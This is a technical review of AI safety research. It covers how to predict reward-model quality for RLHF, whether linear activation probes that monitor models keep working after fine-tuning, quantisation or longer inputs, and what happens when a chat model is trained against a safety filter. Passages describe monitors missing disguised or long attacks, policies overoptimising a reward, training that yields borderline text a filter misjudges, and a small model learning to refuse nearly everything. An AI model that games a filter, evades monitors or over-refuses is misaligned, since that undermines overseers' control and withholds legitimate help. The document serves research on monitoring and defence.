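To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters. ArmoRM, a public reward model, stood in for the true reward and labelled all the preference data. The team trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses by other models from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They also made an artificial reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance by dividing the true reward by 1,000 on half the prompts.

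| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

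The first five rows show most clearly the risk of relying on a fixed benchmark. A developer testing on UltraFeedback would choose the reward model trained without any of the policy's responses, which is the worst of the five at judging those responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this one were poor at training policies and tended to cause overoptimisation.

The artificial reward model raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs (training passes), training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. In longer runs, true quality levelled off sooner with the learned reward models and sometimes fell, so reward variance is mainly a guide to early progress.

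After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality, but only 0.41 when the team repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain in both experiments, at 0.94 and 0.89. Accuracy by itself had a negative correlation in the first experiment, partly because the team included a reward model built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. All of these correlations are imprecise because they come from so few reward models.

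Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama policies against each of four public reward models, a crossed design that the RewardBench 2 runs lack. The best reward model differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B's scores had the highest variance for every policy, and training against it produced the largest rise in its own score. But because it was inaccurate, true quality didn't rise to match.

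In best-of-N selection, it makes no difference how far the top-scoring response outscores the others, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. This helps explain why benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-N results much better than PPO results.

### Forecasting what a policy will do

Reward variance predicts how fast a policy will move but not in which direction. Wang and colleagues forecast the direction from the same kind of data. For a small training step, the average of any measurable feature $f$ of the responses changes by about

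$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f] \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the covariance is taken over the policy's responses to the same prompt. If $f$ is the reward itself, the covariance is the reward variance. If $f$ is true quality $q$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(q,r) = \rho\,\sigma_q\,\sigma_r,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between quality and reward and the $\sigma$s are their standard deviations. Quality therefore improves quickly only if the reward model is right about the policy's responses (a high $\rho$) and separates them clearly (a high $\sigma_r$). This is a good reason for an average of accuracy and variance to predict better than either one.

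Wang and colleagues used the formula to forecast the effect of editing a reward model by replacing $r$ with the change in reward. Suppose an edit adds 0.2 to the score of every answer that contains a list. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 for a policy that uses lists in half its answers, and about 0.004 for one that uses them in 2%. The edit should therefore initially push the first policy toward lists about 13 times as strongly as the second.

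Researchers made eight edited versions of a reward model, which raised or lowered the scores for headings and bold text, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. They trained each of six 1.7-billion-parameter policies against all eight versions and an unedited control, for 54 runs. Before training, they forecast the changes in behaviour using 16 responses to each of 200 prompts. The forecasts explained 82% of the change in behaviour after 200 steps and got the direction right in all 20 cases where they agreed across the six policies. A simpler method, which deletes a feature from a response and records the drop in score, explained 50%.

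These figures exclude two of the eight edits, for which 48% and 30% of the responses reached the length limit. The team set the exclusion rule in advance, but a developer would especially want to be warned about runaway length.

Quality was harder to forecast. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the reward model's score and the average score of two stronger reward models, and tried to predict which edits would widen it most. Over the first 30 steps, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking of the eight edits had reversed, although the ranking for a set of ordinary reward model upgrades held. A forecast based on the starting policy's responses can become inaccurate once training changes those responses, which is also why overoptimisation eventually sets in.

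### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Work required | Human labels | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Score a fixed set of responses | Already in the benchmark, if used | The policy's own responses |
| Accuracy with a check on reasons | Have a strong model compare written reasons | Already in the benchmark, if used | The policy's own responses; ordinary reward models give no reasons |
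| SEAM | Create about 30 worse answers per prompt and score them | None beyond a reference answer | Errors on answers outside the created set |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | Sample and label pairs | New labels for each policy | How far apart the scores are |
| Reward variance | Sample and score about 5,000 responses | None | Whether the scores are right |
| Covariance forecast | Sample and score about 3,200 responses | None for style; a trusted judge for quality | Changes later in training |
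| Trial training run | Up to hundreds of GPU-hours | People or a trusted judge to assess the result | Other policies and longer runs |

A developer can use a benchmark to discard bad reward models, then measure the reward variance of the rest on the policy's own responses. Sampling and scoring a few thousand responses takes little compute compared with training. The developer still needs to check the remaining reward models against human judgement, because a model can also produce high variance by scoring bad responses far above good ones.

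That check needs more than a few dozen labels, but not a huge number. With 500 labelled pairs and an accuracy around 65%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. That is probably enough to distinguish the best and worst of the five learned reward models in Razin and colleagues' table, at 66.0% and 58.7%, but not two models as close as 66.0% and 65.6%. Using the same pairs for every reward model makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

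A trial run is still worth doing for the last two or three candidates, since no measure that takes less compute has reliably predicted a collapse. But the run has to be long enough. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the ranking of the edits at step 30 had reversed by step 200.

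## Activation probes after the model is updated

A probe reads a model's activations, so an update to the model can make the probe less accurate even when the model's text stays the same. Studies published in 2026 seem to disagree about how often this happens. One reports that a tiny drift reduces a probe's accuracy to chance, while another reports that heavy retraining barely affects it.

### How a linear probe works

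For each token, a transformer passes a vector from layer to layer, and each layer adds its own output to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. To build a probe, a developer picks a layer, runs a few hundred labelled prompts through the model, and records the vector $h$ at the last token or averages it over several tokens. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, $h$ has 3,584 numbers. Logistic regression then finds weights $w$ and an offset $b$ for which the score

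$$s(h) = w\cdot h + b$$

tends to be positive for unsafe prompts and negative for safe ones.

An update can break a probe without changing the text the model writes. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, harmful prompts give (2, 1), harmless ones give (0, 1), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. An update then swaps the two coordinates, along with the weights the next layer applies to them. Every later computation gives the same result, so the model writes the same text. But harmful prompts now give (1, 2) and harmless ones (1, 0), so the probe gets 1 for both and can't distinguish them.

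Real updates are less tidy, and their effect depends on how the activations move:

| Change in the activations | Effect on the probe's scores | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The same vector added for every text | All scores move by the same amount | None, though the threshold may now be wrong |
| Movement perpendicular to $w$ | None | None |
| Rotation of all the activations together | Safe and unsafe scores usually move closer together | Usually a gradual fall |
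| Different random noise for each text | Scores scatter | A fall toward 0.5 |

### A simulated collapse

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on simulated model updates. The team took 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic, recorded the last-token vectors from two small Qwen models, and scaled each vector to length 1. A logistic regression fitted to these vectors separated toxic from harmless comments with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. To simulate an update without changing the models, the team altered the vectors of the test comments and scored them with the same classifier.

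The researchers tested three ways of altering the comments' vectors, each with a strength $\sigma$. Gaussian drift adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate. Directional drift adds the same fixed vector of length $\sigma$ to every comment's vector. Subspace drift applies the same partial rotation to all the vectors. After each change, the researchers rescaled the vectors to length 1.

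When the noise strength $\sigma$ was below 0.01, AUROC fell by less than 5%. At $\sigma = 0.028$, AUROC was 0.4975, no better than guessing, and it stayed near 0.5 at higher strengths. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong verdicts had a confidence above 80%. A developer who tracked only average confidence could easily miss such a failure, because confidence depends on how far a score is from zero, and noise can push a score to the wrong side of zero without bringing it closer to zero.

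The paper describes a drift of 0.02 as about 1° of rotation, but its formula for Gaussian drift gives a much larger angle. Noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates has a length of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{d} = 0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60,$$

compared with 1 for the original vector. In so many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the vector, so the angle is about $\arctan 0.60$, or 31°. The paper's appendix has the square of this length, 896 × 0.0004 = 0.358, in a calculation of signal and noise, but doesn't convert it to an angle. The figure of 1° fits only directional drift, for which the formula gives 1.1°. For subspace drift it gives 1.8°.

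Directional drift raises a different problem. If $v$ is the fixed direction and $z$ is a comment's vector, the new score before rescaling is

$$w\cdot(z+\sigma v) + b = (w\cdot z + b) + \sigma\, w\cdot v.$$

The last term is the same for every comment, so neither the ranking nor AUROC can change. Rescaling to length 1 affects some comments slightly more than others, but at $\sigma = 0.02$ the difference is typically below 0.1%. Yet the paper reports that all three kinds of drift reduced AUROC to between about 0.46 and 0.52 at full strength.

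Gaussian drift should substantially harm the probe's performance, but the formula doesn't explain such a sudden collapse. The appendix assumes a typical score of about 1 and gets a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79, which it treats as close to the point of failure. With those numbers, the noise would push a typical score across zero only about 5% of the time. Random noise also degrades a ranking gradually. If the scores follow a bell curve and noise of 0.01 lowers AUROC from 0.85 to 0.80, noise of 0.028 would lower it to about 0.68. Something the published formulas leave out therefore seems to have contributed to the collapse. The team has released its code, so others can look for the cause.

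Sahoo and colleagues also report that toxic and harmless comments were about 20% harder to separate in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model. But the instruction-tuned model has 4 billion parameters and the base model has 0.6 billion, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. They acknowledge in the appendix that real updates may move activations differently from the simulated drift.

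### Real successors

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested real updates by training probes on four base models and applying them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's own chat model. The other was a reasoning model that the Chinese lab DeepSeek distilled by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its stronger R1 model.

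Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording. For example, it pairs a prompt about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. For each test, Tsatsos held out a whole type of safe prompt along with its unsafe counterpart, so the probe couldn't rely on near-copies of the test prompts in its training data.

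Tsatsos also measured how far each update rotated the safety direction, which runs from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones.

| Base model | AUROC on the base model | Distilled model: rotation | Distilled model: change in AUROC | Chat model: rotation | Chat model: change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
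| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

On prompts from OR-Bench, a separate benchmark, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The XSTest results are less precise than they look because XSTest has only 450 prompts. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the confidence interval allows for a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that this interval is too narrow. A large loss in all four families is unlikely, though, since both prompt sets gave similar results.

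A rotation of 31° should in fact cost a good probe only a few points. Suppose safe and unsafe prompts form two equal, round clouds of activations. The distance between their average scores, in units of the spread, is then

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Rotating the clouds by an angle $\theta$ away from the probe's direction multiplies $d'$ by $\cos\theta$. A probe trained directly on the distilled Qwen2.5-14B has an AUROC of 0.923, which gives a $d'$ of 2.02. Multiplying by $\cos 31.2° = 0.855$ lowers $d'$ to 1.72 and AUROC to 0.889. The transferred probe actually reached 0.903. In all four distilled models, the probe kept more of the separation than this formula predicts, possibly because some of the rotation was perpendicular to its weights.

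The safety direction also did not rotate unusually far. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. The amount of rotation is therefore a poor indicator of whether a probe still works.

### Why the two results differ

The size of the change doesn't explain the conflict. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared each prompt's activation before and after distillation and found an average cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96, depending on the model. This corresponds to an angle of 16° to 38°, a range that includes the 31° from the simulated noise.

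Simulated Gaussian drift moves each comment's activation vector in its own random direction, which scatters the scores. A real update changes one set of weights that processes every prompt, so the activations for similar prompts tend to move in similar ways and the two groups stay apart. The simulation shows what independent noise might do to a classifier, but it isn't a reliable way to estimate the damage from an ordinary update.

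Even so, a developer who reuses an old probe may need a new threshold. At the same default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmful-sounding but benign prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. AUROC hardly changed, but a filter built on these probes would have blocked many more harmless requests.

### Quantisation and fine-tuning

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested smaller and more routine changes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, while leaving the original weights unchanged. QLoRA trains the adapter on top of a quantised model.

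Duan trained probes for harmful requests, private information, high-stakes situations and the XSTest distinction, at six layers of each model. Duan then kept each probe fixed while the model changed and recorded the change in AUROC for 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share of probes losing at least 0.05 | Share falling below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
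| Quantisation (five methods) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation methods aim to reproduce the original model's computations, so it makes sense that they leave the probes almost intact. Fine-tuning does not have this aim. Merging a LoRA adapter into the model's weights, instead of running it alongside them, made almost no difference. LoRA and QLoRA are harder to compare, because the LoRA figures cover adapters for general instructions, safety and privacy, while the QLoRA figures cover only safety adapters.

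The number of combinations makes the evidence look broader than it is. All 1,680 fine-tuning results come from eight trained adapters, four for each model, and many of the results therefore share the same cause. The figures also weight all six layers equally, while a developer would normally choose the best one.

How often probes degraded depended heavily on what they detected. Across all updates, 57.1% of the results for private information showed a loss of at least 0.05, compared with 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for XSTest. The privacy probes were the weakest before the updates, and some of the adapters had been trained to rewrite text containing private information. Training a model on a subject may well disturb the features that a probe for that subject uses. But safety training left the XSTest probes fairly stable, so the subject of the training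 doesn't fully explain the losses.

Duan's XSTest result agrees well with Tsatsos's, but Bakker and Louizos (2026) found larger losses in a partial replication, reported in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, using only 256 or 512 examples. Averaged over six layers, the XSTest probes lost 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC on the smaller model and 0.05 to 0.08 on the larger one. As in Duan's study, quantisation caused smaller losses than fine-tuning.

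Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples harmed these probes more than DeepSeek's fine-tuning on 800,000 harmed Tsatsos's. The choice of layer probably explains part of this, since Tsatsos used the layer that worked best on the training prompts, while the replication averaged over good and bad layers. Tsatsos also averaged over the last eight tokens of the plain prompt. Duan and the replication used only the final token before the model begins its reply, where training a model to refuse might have a larger effect. No experiment has varied these choices one at a time, so a developer can't judge the risk from the amount of fine-tuning.

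### Repairing a stale probe

A stale probe usually fails because the updated model represents the same distinction differently, and seldom because the model has lost it. New probes that Duan trained on 42 of the updated combinations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

Duan also repaired old probes without labels. The method runs the same prompts through the old and new models and finds a matrix $A$ that maps each new activation $h'$ back to the old one, so that $Ah' \approx h$. The old probe then scores $Ah'$. In a set of 216 tests, 111 probes needed repair, and the method met the study's lenient standard, recovering at least half of the lost AUROC, for all of them. The actual results were much better than this standard required. Privacy probes that had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs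 of activations made the probes worse, which shows that the method depends on pairing activations from the same prompt.

Realignment may not save much work for a developer who still has the training set for a probe that scores prompts. The prompts and their labels stay the same after an update, so the developer can run them through the new model and refit the probe without labelling anything. Realignment is more useful to an outside auditor who has the probe but not its training data, although the auditor still needs activations from both versions of the model. Probes that score a model's responses are harder to refit, because the new model produces new responses that need new labels. They may also degrade faster. In a small check of 12 combinations, Duan found an average loss of 0.082 for probes on responses and 0.030 for probes on prompts.

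A developer with many probes to check could start with those most likely to fail. Duan trained a predictor on facts available before the update is tested, such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. When there was time to recheck only 30% of the combinations, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the large losses than a simple table of past averages did. It was not clearly better than the table on a model it hadn't seen, but this was a weak test because there were only two models.

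### Anchored probes

A probe can't normally move to an unrelated model, because the two models use different coordinates and often different numbers of them. Bakker and Louizos get around this by describing each activation by its distance from a shared set of examples, called anchors. Every model processes the same anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$. For a new text $x$, the method computes the angle between its activation and each anchor's:

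$$R_i(x) = \arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(a_i)\|}.$$

Here $g$ joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long vector, so nobody has to decide which layers correspond. With 300 anchors, every model's activations become a list of 300 angles, and a probe trained on one model's angles can score another's. Swapping coordinates leaves all angles unchanged, so this would completely solve the problem in the swapped-coordinates example, provided the updated model also processed the anchors.

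The researchers trained probes on some models and tested them on others from the same pool, choosing each probe by how well it worked on the remaining models. The test model supplied no labels. These are the AUROCs:

| Task | Ordinary probe trained on the test model | Anchored probe trained on the test model | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
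| Correct option, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe responses, BeaverTails prompts | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe responses, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Ordinary safety probes moved directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same number of coordinates, averaged 0.497. Three of the four anchored transfers between these models scored 0.82 to 0.90, but the fourth, from Mistral to Llama on BeaverTails, scored 0.43. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was close to guessing.

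The losses can be larger when the threshold is strict enough for practical use. On the maths task, at a 10% false positive rate, an anchored probe trained on the test model recognised 49.1% of correct solutions, while one trained on another model recognised 38.7%.

The method failed when Bakker and Louizos moved the maths probes to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.524, compared with 0.787 for a probe trained on GPT-OSS. The model's activations therefore contained the information, but in a form that the other models' probes couldn't use. Trivia probes transferred to the same model successfully. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, but it differs from the other models in too many ways to attribute the failure to that alone. The probes had worked well across the original four models, so the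 selection process gave no sign of the failure, which could be detected only with labelled examples from GPT-OSS.

The BeaverTails safety probes also seem to transfer poorly to GPT-OSS, scoring 0.575, but that figure is very uncertain because only 1.5% of the model's responses were unsafe, or about three in each test set of 200.

Anchored probes did better than ordinary ones after the refusal training described earlier. The table shows the change in AUROC across the different fine-tuning runs:

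| Model | Ordinary probe, single layers | Anchored probe, single layers | Anchored probe, six layers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.080 to −0.098 | −0.040 to −0.074 | −0.033 to −0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.048 to −0.081 | −0.065 to −0.130 | −0.001 to −0.012 |

The anchors may explain little of the method's success. On Qwen2.5-7B, single-layer anchored probes usually lost more performance than ordinary ones, and only the version that combined six layers held up. The experiment didn't include an ordinary probe on the same six layers, which might have done as well. These tests used anchor activations from the original model. Recomputing them after the update should have helped if the method worked by cancelling out rotations, but for the six-layer probes it made little difference in some cases and reduced performance in others.

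### When the inputs change

A probe can also fail while the model stays the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of them on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on prompts that were mostly code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

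| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention probe over short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

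The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose each of 100 harmful tokens scores +5 and each harmless token scores −1. The harmful request alone averages +5, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens the average is about −1. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but when there are this many harmless tokens, they can still outweigh the harmful ones.

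MultiMax uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, so harmless text can't dilute them. But a longer prompt has more tokens that could trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt of 10,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm about 1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59%. The team's preferred design averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which limits both dilution and false alarms. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

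Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe still handled some shifts in the inputs poorly, missing 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that another model had disguised as part of a story. It did better when a language model checked the roughly 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain. The study covers only prompts about cyberattacks, and many of its comparisons have wide error bars. But its findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, and the effect of prompt length is far too large to be noise. A developer whose new model accepts longer prompts should therefore test old probes at the new length, even if the activations for short prompts have hardly changed.

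### How much of a probe's success is vocabulary

A probe for harmful requests may do little more than detect suspicious words. To test this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on only the text of the prompt, without any language model's activations. The best one counted sequences of three to five characters and gave more weight to the rarer ones.

| Test prompts | Text-only classifier | Probes on the four base models |
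|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.728 | 0.878–0.931 |
| OR-Bench, benign but alarming or toxic | 0.640 | 0.669–0.840 |

On XSTest, the text-only classifier achieved 53% to 60% of the probes' advantage over guessing. On OR-Bench it achieved 41% to 83%, and the highest share was for Llama-3.1-8B, where the probe was only 0.03 better. These shares are only a rough guide, because a probe and a text classifier can get the same prompt right for different reasons. Tsatsos notes that *False Sense of Security* (2026) had found a stronger version of the same problem, in which simple word counts matched the probes.

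Probes could also seem more durable than they are if they rely on vocabulary. An update doesn't change the words in a prompt, and the language model still has to represent them. A probe that depends mainly on alarming words may therefore be more likely to keep working after retraining than one that detects a subtler property, such as whether the model intends to deceive. On XSTest, however, the probes beat the text classifier by a wide margin and still transferred, which suggests that their durability doesn't come only from vocabulary.

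The probes' thresholds transferred poorly between the two sets of prompts. When Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, even on the base model that supplied their training data. Changing the prompts hurt these probes' performance more than changing the model did. Testing the probes on an updated model with only the original prompts would have missed this.

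## Training a model for the filter that will screen it

A developer who can't improve a filter can instead train the chat model to write text that the filter judges accurately. Users see only what the two models produce together, so the errors that matter are those the pair makes by showing harmful text or blocking harmless text.

Let $t$ be the risk score, which is the filter's estimate of the probability that a response is harmful. The filter blocks any response with a score of at least $\tau$. If the scores are calibrated and $p(t)$ describes how the chat model's responses are spread over them, then

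$$\text{harmful and shown} = \int_0^{\tau} t\,p(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{harmless and blocked} = \int_{\tau}^{1} (1-t)\,p(t)\,dt.$$

Changing the chat model changes $p(t)$ and therefore both error rates, even if the filter stays the same. Suppose a filter with a threshold of 0.5 scores 90% of a chat model's responses at 0.02 and 10% at 0.95. Users see harmful text in 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% of responses, and the filter wrongly blocks 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%. The developer then trains the model to avoid being blocked, and the responses that scored 0.95 now score 0.45. The filter blocks nothing, and harmful text reaches users in 1.8% + 0.1 × 45% = 6.3% of responses.

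### When training produces borderline text

Whether training has this effect depends on the reward. Suppose the original model answers a harmful prompt with blatantly harmful text 80% of the time (score 0.95), borderline text 15% of the time (0.40) and a refusal 5% of the time (0.02). The table shows the best policy for three rewards, with the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.05$.

| Reward | Borderline text | Refusals |
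|---|---|---|
| 1 for passing the filter, 0 for being blocked | 75% | 25% |
| Minus the risk score | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Minus the risk score, plus 0.5 for any answer that isn't a refusal | 97% | 3% |

A pass-or-fail reward raises the probability of every output below the filter's threshold by the same factor, so the model keeps its old preference for borderline text over refusals. A reward based on the score itself favours refusals, because they score lowest. Adding a reward for helpfulness brings the borderline text back. Developers nearly always want helpful answers, so it is reasonable to worry about borderline text, but training against a filter doesn't necessarily produce it.

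### The case for avoiding the threshold

In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2025) compare the value of showing a response with the value of blocking it, and argue that a chat model should avoid scores near the filter's threshold on either side. They call their training method Boundary Guidance.

If the filter shows a response, the user gains a benefit $u$, and society loses 1 if the response is harmful. The expected value is $u - t$, which falls as the risk score $t$ rises. If the filter blocks the response, the only loss is $\lambda$ to the user when the response was harmless. The expected value is $-\lambda(1-t)$, which rises with the risk score because a wrongful block becomes less likely.

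An optimal threshold shows a response whenever showing it is worth more than blocking it. The two values are equal at

$$\tau^* = \frac{u+\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $u = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, the optimal threshold is 0.5:

| Risk score | Value if shown | Value if blocked | Value with the optimal filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
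| 0.75 | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 1 | −0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is lowest at the threshold. A response at the threshold is as likely to be harmful as harmless, so the filter is wrong half the time whether it blocks or allows it.

The proof holds $u$ constant, so it assumes that risky answers are no more useful than safe ones. That can be false, since a precise answer about drug doses may score higher than a vague one and also be more useful to the patient who asked.

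### Bad thresholds and confident mistakes

If the threshold is badly set, the system's value still falls up to the threshold and rises beyond it, but it also jumps at the threshold. Suppose the developer in the example sets the threshold at 0.8 instead of 0.5. A response just below 0.8 has a value of about −0.60, and one just above it has a value of −0.12. Only responses just below the threshold are then especially bad, so a reward that treats both sides alike is wrong.

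A worse problem arises if the training reward starts rising with risk at a score of 0.5 but the deployed filter blocks only at 0.8. The model can then earn more reward by making a response that scores 0.6 riskier, and users will still see that response unless its score reaches 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 is also not neutral. If a wrongful block is as bad as a harmful response ($\lambda = 1$) and a good answer is worth 0.5, the optimal threshold is 0.75.

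The argument also assumes that $t$ is the true probability of harm. If a filter scores a harmful response 0.02, Boundary Guidance treats that response as almost ideal and makes it more common. Training can then move the model from text the filter is uncertain about to text it is confidently wrong about, which is a form of overoptimisation. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method works only if the filter is more accurate far from its threshold than near it.

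Liu and colleagues found that guard models are overconfident, which also limits what the method can do. An overconfident filter scores few responses near the threshold, and many of its mistakes may be far from it.

### The Boundary Guidance experiments

Ball and Haupt trained four chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Llama Guard 2 supplied the risk score $t$, and a public reward model from Skywork supplied the helpfulness score $u$. The paper gives the reward as

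$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} u(x,y) + t(x,y) & \text{if } t(x,y) \ge 0.5,\\ u(x,y) - t(x,y) & \text{if } t(x,y) < 0.5.\end{cases}$$

As printed, the formula doesn't match the argument. A certainly harmful response gets one point more than an equally helpful, certainly harmless one. The paper describes the formula as equal to the system's value "up to constants", but the missing constant of −1 applies only above 0.5, so leaving it out changes which responses training favours. The formula also rewards the helpfulness of blocked text, which no user sees. A second version of the reward, which uses only the filter's score, includes the constant. It gives $-(1-t)$ above 0.5 and $-t$ below, so certainly harmful and certainly harmless text both get zero.

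The training set had 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreaks, 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. Training responses were limited to 96 tokens. For the test, the team put the same kind of filter behind the tuned and untuned models and gave them 1,000 new prompts. GPT-4.1 graded helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harmfulness from 0 to 3, and the team weighted the grades to match the mix of prompts in training.

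| Model | Measure | Untuned | Filter and helpfulness rewards | Filter reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Helpfulness | 2.13 | 2.26 | 1.40 |
| | Harmfulness | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Helpfulness | 2.72 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| | Harmfulness | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Helpfulness | 2.63 | 2.66 | 2.67 |
| | Harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Helpfulness | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.80 |
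| | Harmfulness | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Harmfulness fell in every case. Helpfulness barely changed in the three larger models, with or without the helpfulness reward. The smallest model became slightly more helpful when trained with both rewards, but when trained on the filter's score alone, it learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness fell from 2.13 to 1.40.

On plainly harmful questions, the three larger models became both less harmful and less helpful, a trade-off that is not visible in the averages. The 14-billion-parameter model's helpfulness on these questions fell by 0.33. Ordinary refusal training would have much the same effect, which is what a developer wants for many of these questions.

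The results also depend on which model judges them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, like GPT-4.1, rated the models trained on the filter's score alone as less harmful than the untuned models. But its helpfulness ratings fell by 0.24 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and by 0.20 for Gemma, while GPT-4.1's had risen slightly for both. By Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings, only the largest model was still better on both measures.

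### The missing comparison

These results show that training against a filter can make the filtered system less harmful, but not that avoiding the threshold is the reason. The paper compares its models with untuned ones, not with a chat model trained simply to minimise blocking, the practice it criticises. It also doesn't report how many responses scored near the threshold before or after training.

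The two kinds of training may differ less than the argument implies. When the risk score $t$ is below 0.5, the filter-only reward is $-t$, the same reward a developer would use to minimise it. The filter blocked between 33 and 178 of the 1,000 responses from each untuned model. If its blocking threshold was 0.5, the two rewards would be identical for the other 82% to 97% of each model's responses.

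A better test would train copies of one model with each reward, keep the helpfulness reward the same, and publish the distribution of risk scores. People would also need to label responses with scores far from the threshold to catch the filter's confident mistakes.

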